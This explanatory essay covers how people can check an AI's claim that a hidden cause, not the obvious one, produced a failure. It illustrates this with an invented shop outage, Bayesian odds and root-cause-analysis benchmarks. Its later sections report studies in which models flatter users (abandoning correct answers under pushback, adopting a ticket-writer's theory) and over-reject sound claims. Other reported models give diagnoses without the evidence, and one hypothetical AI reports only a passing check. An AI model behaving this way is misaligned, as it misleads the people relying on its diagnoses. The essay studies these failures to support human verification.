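# How humans can verify an AI's claim that the real cause is not the obvious one

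## What an AI claims when it names an unexpected cause

Root-cause analysis is the search for the fault that started a failure, rather than the symptoms it produced. Engineers do it after an outage, and doctors and fraud investigators do versions of it when they diagnose a patient or trace missing money. AI systems now help with all of this work, and sometimes they name a cause nobody involved had suspected. The people in charge then have to decide whether to believe it. They can compare it with what usually goes wrong, look for traces it should have left, or change something and watch what happens. These methods test different things, because an AI that names an unexpected cause is making more than one claim.

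### An outage with two explanations

In an invented case, an online shop releases a new version of its software at 2:00 in the afternoon. At 2:10 the checkout page, which normally loads in one second, starts to take eight. The engineers blame the release. An AI system with access to the server logs instead blames a backup job that normally runs at night, but failed the night before and restarted by itself at 2:08. According to the AI, the job is copying the whole database, which keeps the database's disk constantly busy, so every checkout has to wait to read from that disk.

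The release is the obvious cause, the explanation the people involved would accept before hearing from the AI. The AI's answer is a hidden-cause claim, a statement, true or false, that something other than the obvious cause produced the outcome.

### What it means to call the backup a cause

The usual starting point is a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened had one thing been different. The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on such statements in 1973. In its simplest form, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), an event *e* depends causally on an event *c* if *e* would not have occurred without *c*. Lawyers call this the but-for test. Applied to the shop, the claim is that the checkout would not have slowed but for the backup.

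The test must exclude reasoning backward from an effect to its cause. Suppose a backup sets off a disk alarm at 2:09 and also slows the checkout. Someone could argue that if the alarm had not gone off, the backup could not have been running and the checkout would not have been slow, so the alarm caused the slowdown. Lewis ruled this out by keeping everything before the alarm as it was and removing only the alarm. The backup still runs and the checkout is still slow, so the alarm did not cause the slowdown.

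Nobody can observe what would have happened, so much recent work defines causes through interventions. An intervention changes only the suspected cause, from outside, to see whether the outcome changes. James Woodward, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, calls such a change "surgical" and lists its requirements. The intervention alone must set the suspected cause, and it must not affect the outcome except through that cause. Nothing that affects the outcome by another route may have prompted the intervention, and the outcome's other causes must stay as they were. An engineer who pauses the backup and touches nothing else comes close to meeting these requirements. Restarting the database server stops the backup but also clears stuck connections, so either change could explain a recovery afterwards.

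Interventions matter because two things can occur together without either causing the other. A confounder is a third factor that influences both the suspected cause and the outcome. The standard example is air pressure, which moves the needle of a barometer and also brings storms. Write *X* for the barometer reading and *Y* for the storm. Observing a low reading changes the probability of a storm, so $P(Y \mid X = x)$ differs from $P(Y)$. Pushing the needle down by hand leaves that probability unchanged. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as $P(Y \mid do(X = x)) = P(Y)$, where "do" marks a value that somebody set rather than observed.

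A marker is a feature that predicts an outcome without necessarily causing it. *Probability of Root Cause* (Lu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of chest pain. In its simplified diagram, heart disease causes both chest pain and high blood pressure. Chest pain could therefore help a doctor detect high blood pressure, but a painkiller would not lower the pressure. A new marker is useful, but an AI that finds one has not yet found a cause.

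The but-for test is also known to fail in cases of overdetermination, where two or more causes are each sufficient, so removing one changes nothing. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) describes a forest where lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have burned it down. Under Halpern's modified definition, the lightning and the match together are the cause, and each is part of it. Similarly, if the shop's new release contained a query slow enough to hold up the checkout by itself, pausing the backup would not help, and the engineers might wrongly rule out the backup. They can test for this by removing both suspected causes at once and then restoring each one alone.

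A second cause that would have acted in the first one's absence creates a similar problem. In another of Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown hers. Halpern still counts her throw as the cause by holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit. Similarly, the shop might have a virus scan set to start as soon as the disk is free. An engineer who pauses the backup then has to hold back the scan too, or the scan will keep the checkout slow.

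### One afternoon, or afternoons in general

"The backup slowed the checkout this afternoon" is a claim about a single event, while "Backups slow checkouts" is a general law. Philosophers call the first actual (or token) causation and the second type causation. Evidence for one supports the other less than it seems to. For example, backups might slow checkouts at most shops while this one ran on a separate disk and didn't affect the checkout.

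Lu and colleagues consider patients who all have a poor diet, heart disease and high blood pressure, but whose high blood pressure has different root causes. In one patient, the diet led to the heart disease, which raised the blood pressure, so the diet is the root cause. In another, the heart disease arose independently of diet and is the root cause. In others, neither factor makes any difference to the blood pressure. An AI that names the root cause for one patient is therefore making a claim that goes beyond the general pattern, even if it learned that pattern from a million patients.

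Lu and colleagues define a root cause as a cause with nothing further upstream acting on the outcome through it. The saturated disk is a cause of the slow checkout but not the root, since the backup acts through it. Fixing a cause close to the symptom often helps only temporarily. If the engineers kill the backup today but leave the fault that made it fail at night, the backup may well be back tomorrow. An undersized disk would be a contributing cause. Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory, defines this in its causal-analysis procedure as a cause that did not initiate the problem, but without which the problem could not have happened or would have been milder.

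Asking for the cause of each cause until the answers run out can lead to the wrong root cause, because A can cause B and B can cause C without A causing C. The philosopher Ned Hall imagined a hiker who sees a boulder coming, ducks, and walks on. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking allowed the hiker to keep walking, but few people would say that the boulder caused the hiker to keep walking.

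### Both explanations can be right

Asking whether the release or the backup caused the delay may be a mistake, because both could be causes. Suppose the new release makes each checkout read from the database forty times, where the old version read twice. On an idle disk, nobody would notice the extra reads. While the backup is running, every read waits, and the forty waits add up to seven seconds. Either change alone would have been harmless, so both pass the but-for test. The two faults could also be independent, with the release adding three seconds and the backup four.

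Current AI systems are poor at identifying independent causes that each explain part of a problem. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in simulated production systems, such as greenhouses, bioreactors and data centres, where a hidden causal model determines the result of any experiment. An AI agent gets 15 experiments to work out which of about 25 controls to change. Its repair passes if it recovers at least 90% of the improvement that the best known repair would bring. When the main trap was a misleading correlate of the outcome, Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 53% of the systems, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol each repaired 61%. When two independent causes each explained part of the loss, the three models repaired 2%, 6% and 0%, respectively.

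Some of the failures behind those low numbers may be half-right answers, because an agent that finds and fixes only one of two causes fails the 90% test. The numbers are also uncertain because the two GPT models faced only six systems of this type, three times each. Chen and colleagues assigned the controls' causal roles at random, which made knowledge of real greenhouses unreliable, whereas an AI looking at a real shop can rely more on what it already knows. Half-right answers are still the danger in the checkout case. Even if the AI is correct about the backup, the release may be partly to blame, so the engineers should keep investigating the release.

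### Three claims in one answer

When the AI reports that the logs show a backup saturating the disk and that the backup therefore slowed the checkout, it makes claims about the cause, the records and itself. Any of these claims can be false while another is true.

| Claim | In the shop | Methods that test it |
|---|---|---|
| About the cause: X produced the outcome | The backup slowed the checkout | Removing or recreating the suspected cause; an independent test, such as a biopsy in medicine; an investigation, where the claim accuses somebody |
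| About the records: the available evidence supports this | The logs favour the backup over the release | Weighing the evidence against prior odds (how likely each cause was beforehand); tracing the steps from cause to symptom; for a statistical pattern, testing it on new data |
| About the AI: it answered as it did because of those records | The log entries drove the answer | Auditing the explanation, for instance with ablation tests, which remove a cited reason and ask again |

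The claim about the cause can be true when the records are too thin to support it. If the logs sampled the disk once an hour, "the backup" would be a lucky guess. The opposite failure, records that fit a false cause perfectly, is harder to notice, and a small piece of algebra from Woodward's encyclopedia entry shows how it arises. Let *X* be the number of shoppers, *Y* the delay at the disk and *Z* the checkout time, with *U* and *V* standing for everything left out. One theory of the shop is

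$Y = aX + U$ and $Z = bX + cY + V$.

Here shoppers slow the disk, and both the shoppers and the disk slow the checkout. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

$Z = dX + W$, where $d = b + ac$ and $W = cU + V$.

Read as a separate theory, this version has no arrow from the disk to the checkout. It still implies exactly the same correlations, because *U* is still part of *W* and makes the disk delay and the checkout time vary together. The two theories' predictions differ only when somebody intervenes. Cutting the disk delay by one second shortens the checkout by *c* seconds under the original theory and has no effect under the rewritten one. An experiment would show which theory is right, and knowledge of how the checkout software uses the disk might too, but more afternoons of the same measurements would not.

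The claim about the AI can be false even when the other two are true. Many published incident reports attribute a slow database to a backup job. A model trained on them might answer "backup" because that answer is common in the reports, then cite whichever log entries fit. The answer would be right and the evidence real, but the model would give the same answer for a later slowdown with a different cause.

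Researchers have begun to score the parts of an AI's diagnosis separately. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of language models that diagnose cloud software failures, compares the named root cause with the known fault, checks whether the predicted path from fault to symptom exists in a map of the system, and separately assesses the model's written reasoning. Even sound written reasoning may not be what produced the answer. Results in *ACED* show why separate scores matter. Claude Opus 5.5 found a working repair in about 36% of the simulated systems, but it both repaired the system and gave a causal account that passed a separate check in only 17% of those in the evaluation set. Around half of its working repairs therefore came with a causal account that failed the check.

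The claim about the AI matters less when people can test the cause directly. If pausing the backup restores the checkout, and resuming it slows the checkout again, the engineers can ignore the AI's stated reasons for this outage. Nobody can rerun last year's transactions without the suspected fraudster, so the AI's stated reasons matter much more in that case.

### Why these claims are hard to check

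A person checking an unexpected cause usually hasn't considered it before the AI names it. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl treat a causal claim as true or false only relative to a particular model of the world, which is a list of variables and the ways they affect each other. If the engineers' model of the shop includes releases, shoppers and servers but not afternoon backups, they can't identify the backup as the cause by reasoning within that model. Rosenberg and Glymour, in *Actual Causality*, a review of Halpern's book of that name, observe that such theories are meant for circumstances "where almost everything else is known", which is rarely the case for an outage like the one at ten past two.

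For the same reason, a hidden-cause claim is useful even before anyone has confirmed it. It turns an open search into a specific question. *ACED* includes companion tasks whose questions name the comparison to make. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96% on the simplest of these, but it succeeded in under 4% of cases when it had to decide for itself what to test in a failing system. The tasks differ in other ways, and people may not show the same gap, but the result suggests that much of the difficulty is in deciding what to test.

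The person checking the claim may also lack expertise. The shop's manager can see whether the checkout is fast but cannot read disk statistics, and a patient cannot read a scan. Verifiability helps here. It is the degree to which a person can confirm that an answer is correct with less effort than finding it, and it varies widely. Pausing a backup to test a claim takes a minute, while confirming a diagnosis may require surgery.

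People already have an explanation that fits. The release came ten minutes before the slowdown, and releases do break things. People also tend to call whatever departed from routine "the" cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with flowers that die while their owner is on holiday. The gardener and the Queen both failed to water them, but people blame only the gardener, whose job it was. A release is a noticeable departure from routine, with a time and an engineer's name attached, whereas backups run every night and nobody thinks about them. The obvious cause can even seem to pass a test. Suppose the engineers undo the release, which takes twenty minutes, and the backup happens to finish meanwhile. The checkout recovers, the team records the release as the cause, and the next backup that fails at night slows the shop again.

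## How much evidence an unexpected cause needs

The engineers have one good reason to blame the release, because releases slow checkouts far more often than backups do. A claim that the backup is to blame has to overcome that difference. Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much evidence is needed.

### Odds for the checkout

The rule is easiest to use with odds. Write *H* for the hidden cause, *O* for the obvious one and *E* for a piece of evidence. Then

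$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(O \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(O)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid O)}$

The first fraction after the equals sign is the prior odds, which compare the probabilities of the two causes before considering the evidence. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under the hidden cause than under the obvious one. Multiplying them gives the new odds.

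Suppose an AI blames an outage on a backup that was running at the time. The engineers know that a release also went out, and they judge from past outages that the release is 40 times as likely to be at fault, so the prior odds on the backup are 1 to 40. They then look at a stock report that reads from the same disk but uses none of the new code. If the backup is overloading the disk, the report should be slow too, say in 90% of such cases. If the release is to blame, the report would be slow only for some unrelated reason, say in 5% of cases. The report turns out to be slow. The likelihood ratio is 90/5, or 18, so the odds on the backup become 18 to 40. The probability that the cause is the backup rather than the release is then 18/58, or about 31%, so the AI's claim is still probably wrong even though it passed a good test.

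One server is still running the old version of the software, and its checkouts are slow too. If this second test is as strong as the first, the odds rise to (18 × 18) to 40, or 8.1 to 1, which is a probability of about 89%. The second result counts in full only if, whichever cause is real, the first result does not change the chance of the second. Checking the stock report's timing again on another screen would add no evidence, so the probability would stay at 31%.

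A failed test also counts as evidence. A true hidden cause fails this kind of test 10% of the time and a false one fails it 95% of the time, so a failure divides the odds by 9.5. After one pass and one failure, the probability that the backup is the cause is under 5%. This matters when an AI chooses which checks to report. If the release was to blame and the AI ran twenty such checks, one would pass on average, and a report that mentioned only that one would appear to support an unexpected cause.

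Nobody knows the figure of 40 exactly. If the release were only 20 times likelier than the backup at the start, the two passes would raise the probability that the backup is the cause to 94%. If it were 80 times likelier, they would raise it to 80%. A larger problem is that the calculation compares only two causes. A failing disk would also slow both the stock report and the old server. If a failing disk was as likely as the backup beforehand and would lead to both passes as often, the probabilities become 47% for the backup, 47% for the disk and 6% for the release. The tests would then have made the release unlikely without showing that the AI is right about the backup.

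### Evidence that fits both causes

Some evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1. The checkout takes eight seconds, requests are piling up, and customers are abandoning their baskets. All of this fits the release as well as it fits the backup, so the odds stay at 1 to 40. An AI's report could accurately list a dozen such observations without giving the engineers any reason to change those odds. For each observation, they need to ask how surprising it would be if the release were to blame.

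Both causes may be at fault, though so far they have been treated as alternatives. Suppose that 20% of releases are bad enough, and 0.5% of backups heavy enough, to slow the checkout by themselves, and that neither affects the other. The chance that at least one of these problems occurs on a given afternoon is 20.4%. If the checkout is slow and nothing else could have slowed it, the probability of a bad release is 0.20/0.204, or 98%. Suppose the engineers then confirm that the backup was heavy enough to cause the whole delay. The slowdown is no longer evidence of a bad release, so the probability of one drops back to 20%, the share of releases that are bad regardless of the backup. Statisticians call this explaining away.

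Explaining away can also work in reverse, so that finding one cause makes another more likely. If the engineers find a backup too light to slow the checkout on its own, then something else must have contributed, and a release that reads from the database forty times instead of twice becomes more likely.

### How often the AI is right when it disagrees

The AI's answer is itself evidence, but people often judge its worth by the AI's overall accuracy, which can badly mislead them. Suppose that the obvious cause is known to be right in 900 of 1,000 outages. The AI wrongly names a hidden cause in 45 of those 900 and finds the true hidden cause in 60 of the other 100. In the rest, it names the obvious cause. The AI is then right in 915 of the 1,000 outages, but in only 60 of the 105 where it names a hidden cause.

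| | Obvious cause is right | Hidden cause is right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agrees with the obvious cause | 855 | 40 | 895 |
| AI names a hidden cause | 45 | 60 | 105 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The AI is right in 915 of 1,000 cases, or 91.5%, but in only 60 of the 105 cases where it disagrees with the obvious cause, or 57%. Overall accuracy barely reflects this because most of the AI's correct answers agree with the obvious cause. Someone who always blamed the obvious cause would be right 90% of the time and never find a hidden one. A more cautious AI that wrongly disagreed 10 times and found 25 hidden causes would also be right in 91.5% of cases, but 71% of its disagreements would be correct.

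The table also gives the likelihood ratio of a dissent, which is 12 because the AI dissents in 60% of the cases with a hidden cause and 5% of the others. In these 1,000 cases, the obvious cause starts out 9 times as likely as a hidden one, and 57% of the AI's dissents are right. At the shop, where the obvious cause starts out 40 times as likely, the same AI would be right in only 23% of its dissents. A vendor's figure for how often dissents are right may therefore not hold for a different set of customers, even if the AI works equally well for both.

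The engineers could combine the AI's dissent with the slow stock report, which would give odds of 12 × 18 to 40, or about 84% for the backup. This works only if the AI had not already seen the report's timing. If it had, the timing may be why it dissented, in which case the engineers would be counting the same evidence twice.

### When a track record is enough

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out and rejects the view, held by some philosophers, that a good enough track record makes further checking of an AI unnecessary or even harmful. According to this view, if an AI is reliably right more often than a person, that person will be right most often by adopting its answers outright, and weighing those answers against their own reasons would only lower their accuracy.

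The 105 dissents partly support this. The AI is right in 60 of them and the obvious cause is correct in 45, so a person with no other evidence should side with the AI. But people can often get evidence that the AI did not have. If they ran a test as good as the stock report on every dissent and followed the result, they would be right in about 97 of the 105, or 92%.

Such a test stops helping once the AI's record is good enough. A failed test divides the odds by 9.5, so if an AI's dissents are right more than about 90.5% of the time, overruling it because of one failure would reduce accuracy. With a better test, a failure can justify overruling an AI with a better record. If a true hidden cause failed the test only 1% of the time, rather than 10%, a failure would be reason to overrule any AI whose dissents were right less than about 99% of the time. The argument is therefore sound for an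 AI with a very good record when only weak checks are available, but it doesn't justify skipping a check that takes a minute, such as pausing a backup.

*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines a reliable system as one that usually gives adequate results across the kinds of cases in which people use it. For a hidden-cause claim, the record must therefore come from earlier dissents about similar systems. Somebody must have established the true cause in each case without relying on the AI, and the count must include dissents that people dismissed at the time. Few organisations could assemble such a record alone. At the rate in the table, an organisation with 20 outages a year would see about two dissents a year. After ten years, during which the vendor would have replaced the AI several times, it might have 21 dissents, 12 of them right. The true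 rate of correct dissents could then plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 76%.

Deciding which dissents were right is also difficult. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI system that diagnoses software failures in Volvo's driverless mining trucks. Two engineers compared its explanations of 12 past incidents with the known fixes. One accepted an explanation from the system's top three in 4 incidents (33%) and the other in 9 (75%), so the system's track record would depend heavily on which engineer judged it.

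An AI can score well by relying on something irrelevant. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, argues that people can be justified in believing an algorithm's output without seeing how it works, provided that the algorithm is reliable. But Durán does not think that predictive accuracy alone makes it reliable. In 2016 two computer scientists trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photos to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces, and it was right about 95% of the time. Durán argues that they still had no justification for believing that anyone was a criminal from facial traits. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, list four grounds for trusting a computer simulation: a history of successes and failures, verification and validation, tests of whether results hold up when conditions change, and expert knowledge. An AI at the shop could also have a good record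 only because of some quirk of the backup schedule, and start making mistakes when the schedule changed.

Lange proposes deferring to a proven AI by default, except in four situations: the question falls outside the area where people have validated the AI, there are signs of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable expert or AI disagrees, or the user has evidence that the AI probably did not consider. The last situation will be common in outages, because the engineers know things that the logs don't record. Lange gives no numerical threshold for a proven AI, and the calculation above suggests that no single number would work, because the threshold depends on the checks available.

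### Models that give way and models that reject too much

The wording of a question also affects how much evidence the AI's answer provides. Language models tend to go along with what the user seems to believe, which is called sycophancy. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes factual sycophancy as giving a user's unsupported assertion more weight than it warrants. If the engineers write "we think the release did this, do you agree?", the AI may say yes mainly because they suggested it.

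*Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) tested five models on short written cases, each with a causal claim to assess. In one condition, the user called the flawed conclusion obvious and said that colleagues agreed, which changed most models' answers very little. In another, the user responded to every answer, right or wrong, by saying it might not be accurate and asking the model to rethink. GPT-5.2 then abandoned 12.7% of its correct answers, GPT-4 Turbo abandoned 37.9%, and two Claude models abandoned about 75%.

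Asking "are you sure?" is probably the most common check people make, and these results show how uninformative it can be. GPT-5.2 kept 87% of its correct answers and 35% of its wrong ones, so the fact that it kept an answer had a likelihood ratio of about 2.5 in favor of the answer being correct. Claude 3.5 Haiku kept 24% of its correct answers and 95% of its wrong ones, so the fact that it kept an answer was a reason to doubt it. Newer models have replaced all of these, and their rates may be quite different, but a user who does not know a model's rates cannot tell whether keeping an answer is evidence for or against it.

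Chang also found the opposite fault in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which rejected 60% of 50 sound causal claims. In one case, it denied that striking a match had caused it to light, on the grounds that oxygen and the match's chemistry were also necessary. It also rejected 96% of the unsound claims. Somebody using this model to check another AI's claim about a hidden cause should have given little weight to a rejection, which was only 1.6 times as likely for an unsound claim as for a sound one. An endorsement deserved much more weight because it was 10 times as likely for a sound claim as for an unsound one.

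A model may also name a flaw in a claim without rejecting the claim. *CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a larger set of cases that includes Chang's, tested five models on 1,000 claims containing causal traps. The models named the flaw in 77% to 91% of cases, but in about half of all cases they named it and still failed to reject the claim. An AI's reasoning is therefore worth checking for objections that its conclusion leaves out.

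Chang's remedy is Recursive Causal Audit (RCA, unrelated to root-cause analysis). A judging program that does not know the right answer checks whether a model's verdict follows from the model's own reasoning, and sends the verdict back if it does not. The audit can catch a model that reasons to one answer and gives another to please the user, but it will pass a model that reasons consistently from a false premise.

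Chang's finding that stated opinions do little harm may not hold elsewhere. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), every model tested did worse on probability exercises when the user suggested a wrong answer. Some otherwise strong models, including DeepSeek V3.2, were highly vulnerable to suggestions with a plausible justification. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that a stated wrong opinion and a bare "Are you sure?" change a model's answer through different internal mechanisms, so a model that keeps its answer after one may still change it after the other.

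Opinions can also reach a model through the documents it reads. An early version of the Volvo system adopted whatever cause the person filing the incident ticket had suggested. Seegers and colleagues now remove that theory from the description and show it to only one of several AI analysts, which has to look for evidence both for and against it. In one incident, a single AI agent that read the whole ticket followed a misleading theory. But the reporter's theory can still help, and in another incident the only fully correct explanation came from the analyst that had seen it. The engineers at the shop could do something similar by first asking for an explanation of the slowdown without mentioning that they suspect the release, then asking for the evidence for and against the release as the cause.

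### When two models agree

If a second AI also names the backup as the cause, its agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems, because both AIs may have made the same mistake.

*CAUSALVERIFY* (Zhang, Parra and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which nine models estimated the size of a causal effect from a dataset, using a method that compares cases just above and just below a cutoff. Code from all nine ran without error, and six models got the right answer, 1.428. GPT-4o and DeepSeek, which come from different companies, both returned 5.075 because they had restricted the data in the same wrong way, leaving only about 21 usable observations. Someone who consulted only these two would have seen working code and agreement to three decimal places on an answer more than three times the correct value. Working code is weak evidence even without such a coincidence. In a larger test in the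 same paper, 15.5% of 426 analyses that ran without error failed to produce the right estimate.

A second AI's agreement is much weaker evidence when it tends to repeat the first AI's mistakes. In the 1,000 checkout outages above, the odds that one dissenting AI is right are 60 to 45, a probability of 57%. If a second AI with the same abilities made its errors independently, its agreement would multiply those odds by 12 and raise the probability to 94%. If it instead repeated the first AI's dissent 80% of the time when the dissent was right and 50% of the time when it was wrong, its agreement would multiply the odds by only 1.6 and raise the probability to 68%.

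Measured error rates are closer to the second situation. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two responses to a prompt was better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of judges,

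$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n - 1)\rho}$

where *n* is the number of judges and $\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. With three judges and a correlation of 0.56, the result is about 1.4. Judging responses is a different task from finding causes, so the 1.4 may not carry over to outages.

The same pattern appears in other kinds of work. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The task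 closest to causal diagnosis is in *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), where three models worked out why school pupils were going wrong in maths. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with one another but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the consensus of human raters.

Agreement still has some value. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues that consensus among independently trained models can be a good way to select answers, but that whether it works depends on how independent their errors are. Hossain and colleagues found that adding five weaker, openly available models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But more independence did not guarantee a better verdict. The mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

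Seegers and colleagues try to get independent analyses from one model by giving each analyst a different method of investigation, and they rank an explanation higher when several analysts reach it separately. In eight of the nine incidents where an engineer accepted an explanation, more than one analyst had reached the best accepted explanation. Calculating a likelihood ratio also requires knowing how often several analysts converged on explanations that the engineers rejected.

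A second AI is most useful when it has a real chance to disagree. The engineers should not show it the first AI's answer, and where possible they should give it different records, such as the disk's own measurements instead of the checkout logs. If the two AIs name different causes, at least one is wrong or incomplete, and the engineers' next test should distinguish between those two causes.

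## Tracing the path from the claimed cause to the symptom

According to the AI, the backup affected the disk, which affected the database, which slowed the checkout. The chain of steps from a fault to its visible symptom is called the propagation path. Each step should leave a record, so engineers can check an AI's claim one step at a time without touching the running system, even months after the outage.

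### How software root-cause analysis works

Software produces logs, metrics and traces as it runs. Logs are dated text messages, such as "backup started". Metrics are regular measurements, such as how busy a disk is. A trace follows one request, such as a customer's checkout, through every program that handles it and shows how long each took. A large system may consist of dozens of these programs, called services. A dependency graph shows which services call each other and which machines they run on.

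A language model cannot read all of this at once. OpenRCA, a benchmark of 335 failures in three business systems, gives the AI half an hour of records to investigate for each failure. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026) puts those records at about 2 gigabytes. Ordinary software therefore picks out the unusual records first. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, for example, a metric triggers an alert when it moves more than three standard deviations from its average, and a log message triggers one when it reports an error or is rare. An AI agent then reads the alerts, forms a hypothesis, and calls a tool that fetches a service's logs or lists its dependencies. It repeats this until it can name a faulty component, a type of fault and, in some systems, a path to the symptom.

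The service that triggers the alarm is often not the one that failed. If the checkout calls the database and the database is slow, the checkout has to wait, so delays spread in the opposite direction to the calls. Edge Delta's *Blast Radius Bench*, a software vendor's test of 34 models, contains 17 outages, and in every one the service with the most conspicuous symptoms was affected by a failure elsewhere. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) found that in most cases in older benchmarks, the faulty service also had the most prominent symptom, so simple correlation could find it. A good score on those cases is therefore weak evidence that an AI can find a hidden cause.

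### Checking the path in the checkout case

A cause has to come before its effect. The backup restarted at 2:08 and the checkout slowed at 2:10, so the AI's claim passes this test. The release went out at 2:00, so it passes too, although the engineers should ask why new code that was slow in itself took ten minutes to slow the checkout. Small time differences are weak evidence of which event came first, because two machines' clocks may disagree by a few seconds. Many systems, including those in OpenRCA, also record metrics only once a minute, so a fault that spreads within seconds seems to appear everywhere at once.

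The earliest anomaly isn't necessarily the cause. Gopal and Krishnan originally told their agent to favour whichever anomaly began first. When they deleted that instruction, the agent solved a net 8 more cases, though they don't treat the gain as statistically established.

The engineers also need to know whether a real dependency connects the backup to the checkout. Both use the same disk, but the backup never calls the checkout, so a map that shows only calls would not link them, and the engineers might reject a true claim. Edge Delta found that models do worst on its hard outages because the cause is often a shared resource like this, missing from the service graph. The models in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* also focused on the calls in the traces and neglected other relationships, such as which machine a service runs on. Withholding the trace alerts raised the share of valid paths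 by up to 28 percentage points.

A connection on the map proves little, because almost everything in a large system connects to almost everything else. On the harder of that study's two datasets, Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, used tools to explore the map and gave three possible explanations for each failure. At least one of its three paths existed on the map in 73% of cases, but the model named both the right component and the right fault in only 1.7%.

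Each component along the path should therefore show the disturbance that the claim predicts, and it should be large enough to explain the symptom. The checkout takes seven seconds longer than usual. If each checkout reads from the database twice, each read must be waiting about 3.5 seconds. If the disk's records show waits of only 0.175 seconds, the backup explains about a third of a second, and something else has to explain the rest. A release that made forty reads per checkout, as in the earlier example, would account for it. An engineer who checked only whether the disk was busy would have missed the release's part in the delay.

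The last check is whether a rival cause would leave the same records. The engineers can write down what each explanation predicts before they look at the records.

| Record | If the backup alone is to blame | If the release alone is to blame |
|---|---|---|
| How busy the disk is | Very busy from 2:08 | Normal, or busier after 2:00 if the new code reads more |
| Which program is using the disk | Mostly the backup | Mostly the database, serving checkouts |
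| Reads per checkout | Two, as before | Possibly many more |
| Time spent in the checkout's own code | Unchanged | Possibly longer |
| Other programs that use the disk | Slow | Normal, unless the new code has filled the disk |

A busy disk fits both the AI's explanation and the obvious one, so it barely changes the odds between them. The record of which program is using the disk is far more useful. An AI that reports "the disk was saturated, therefore the backup did it" hasn't shown that the backup was using the disk, which is the step that separates its claim from the obvious one.

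### Right answers without the evidence

AI systems often leave out the steps between cause and symptom even when they identify the right cause. The original OpenRCA benchmark recorded only the true cause of each failure, so an AI could score by guessing correctly. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026) argues that such labels cannot distinguish evidence-based reasoning from "keyword luck".

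In *OpenRCA 2.0*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) also labelled the path from cause to symptom. They used failures created by injecting a known fault into a system, so they could trace the effects forward, step by step, to the symptom rather than guess backward from it. They tested 11 leading models on 500 cases. On average, the models named at least one truly faulty service in 76.0% of cases, but connected that service to the symptom by a verified path in only 61.5%. So about one in five of the diagnoses that named a faulty service lacked a verified path. The models named the exact set of causes in only 20.7% of cases. A diagnosis that names a real cause may therefore also name a false one or leave out another real one.

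Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cloud-OpsBench*, looked at what the AI had inspected. They injected faults into two demonstration systems, OnlineBoutique (11 services) and TrainTicket (41 services). For each of 754 cases, they saved the output of a set of diagnostic tools so that every model could investigate the same snapshot of the failure. They also worked out which facts an investigator would need to establish, allowing for different routes to the same conclusion. In one case, a service could not find its backend because it was looking for the wrong label, so an investigator had to see both that label and the one the backend carried.

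GPT-5 named the right component and fault in 68% of cases on both OnlineBoutique and TrainTicket. It was right without collecting all the evidence in 33.1% of all OnlineBoutique cases and 29.4% of all TrainTicket cases, or about 49% and 43% of its correct answers. In a similar example, from a run by GPT-5 or another model, the agent blamed a wrong port number after seeing a database refuse connections on port 34001.

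The agent never looked up the database's actual port, 3306. A stopped database would also have refused the connection. In another investigation, an agent saw response times rise from 2 milliseconds to about 4,000 and blamed a deliberate delay in the service's code. It was right, and the code contained a three-second pause, but the agent had never opened the code.

Wang and colleagues manually checked 100 investigations in which three models reached the correct answer without all the evidence on their required list, to see whether the list was too strict. In 73, the agent had stopped as soon as it saw a suggestive error message or event. In 22, its evidence still fitted more than one cause. Only 5 had reached the answer by a valid route that the list had missed.

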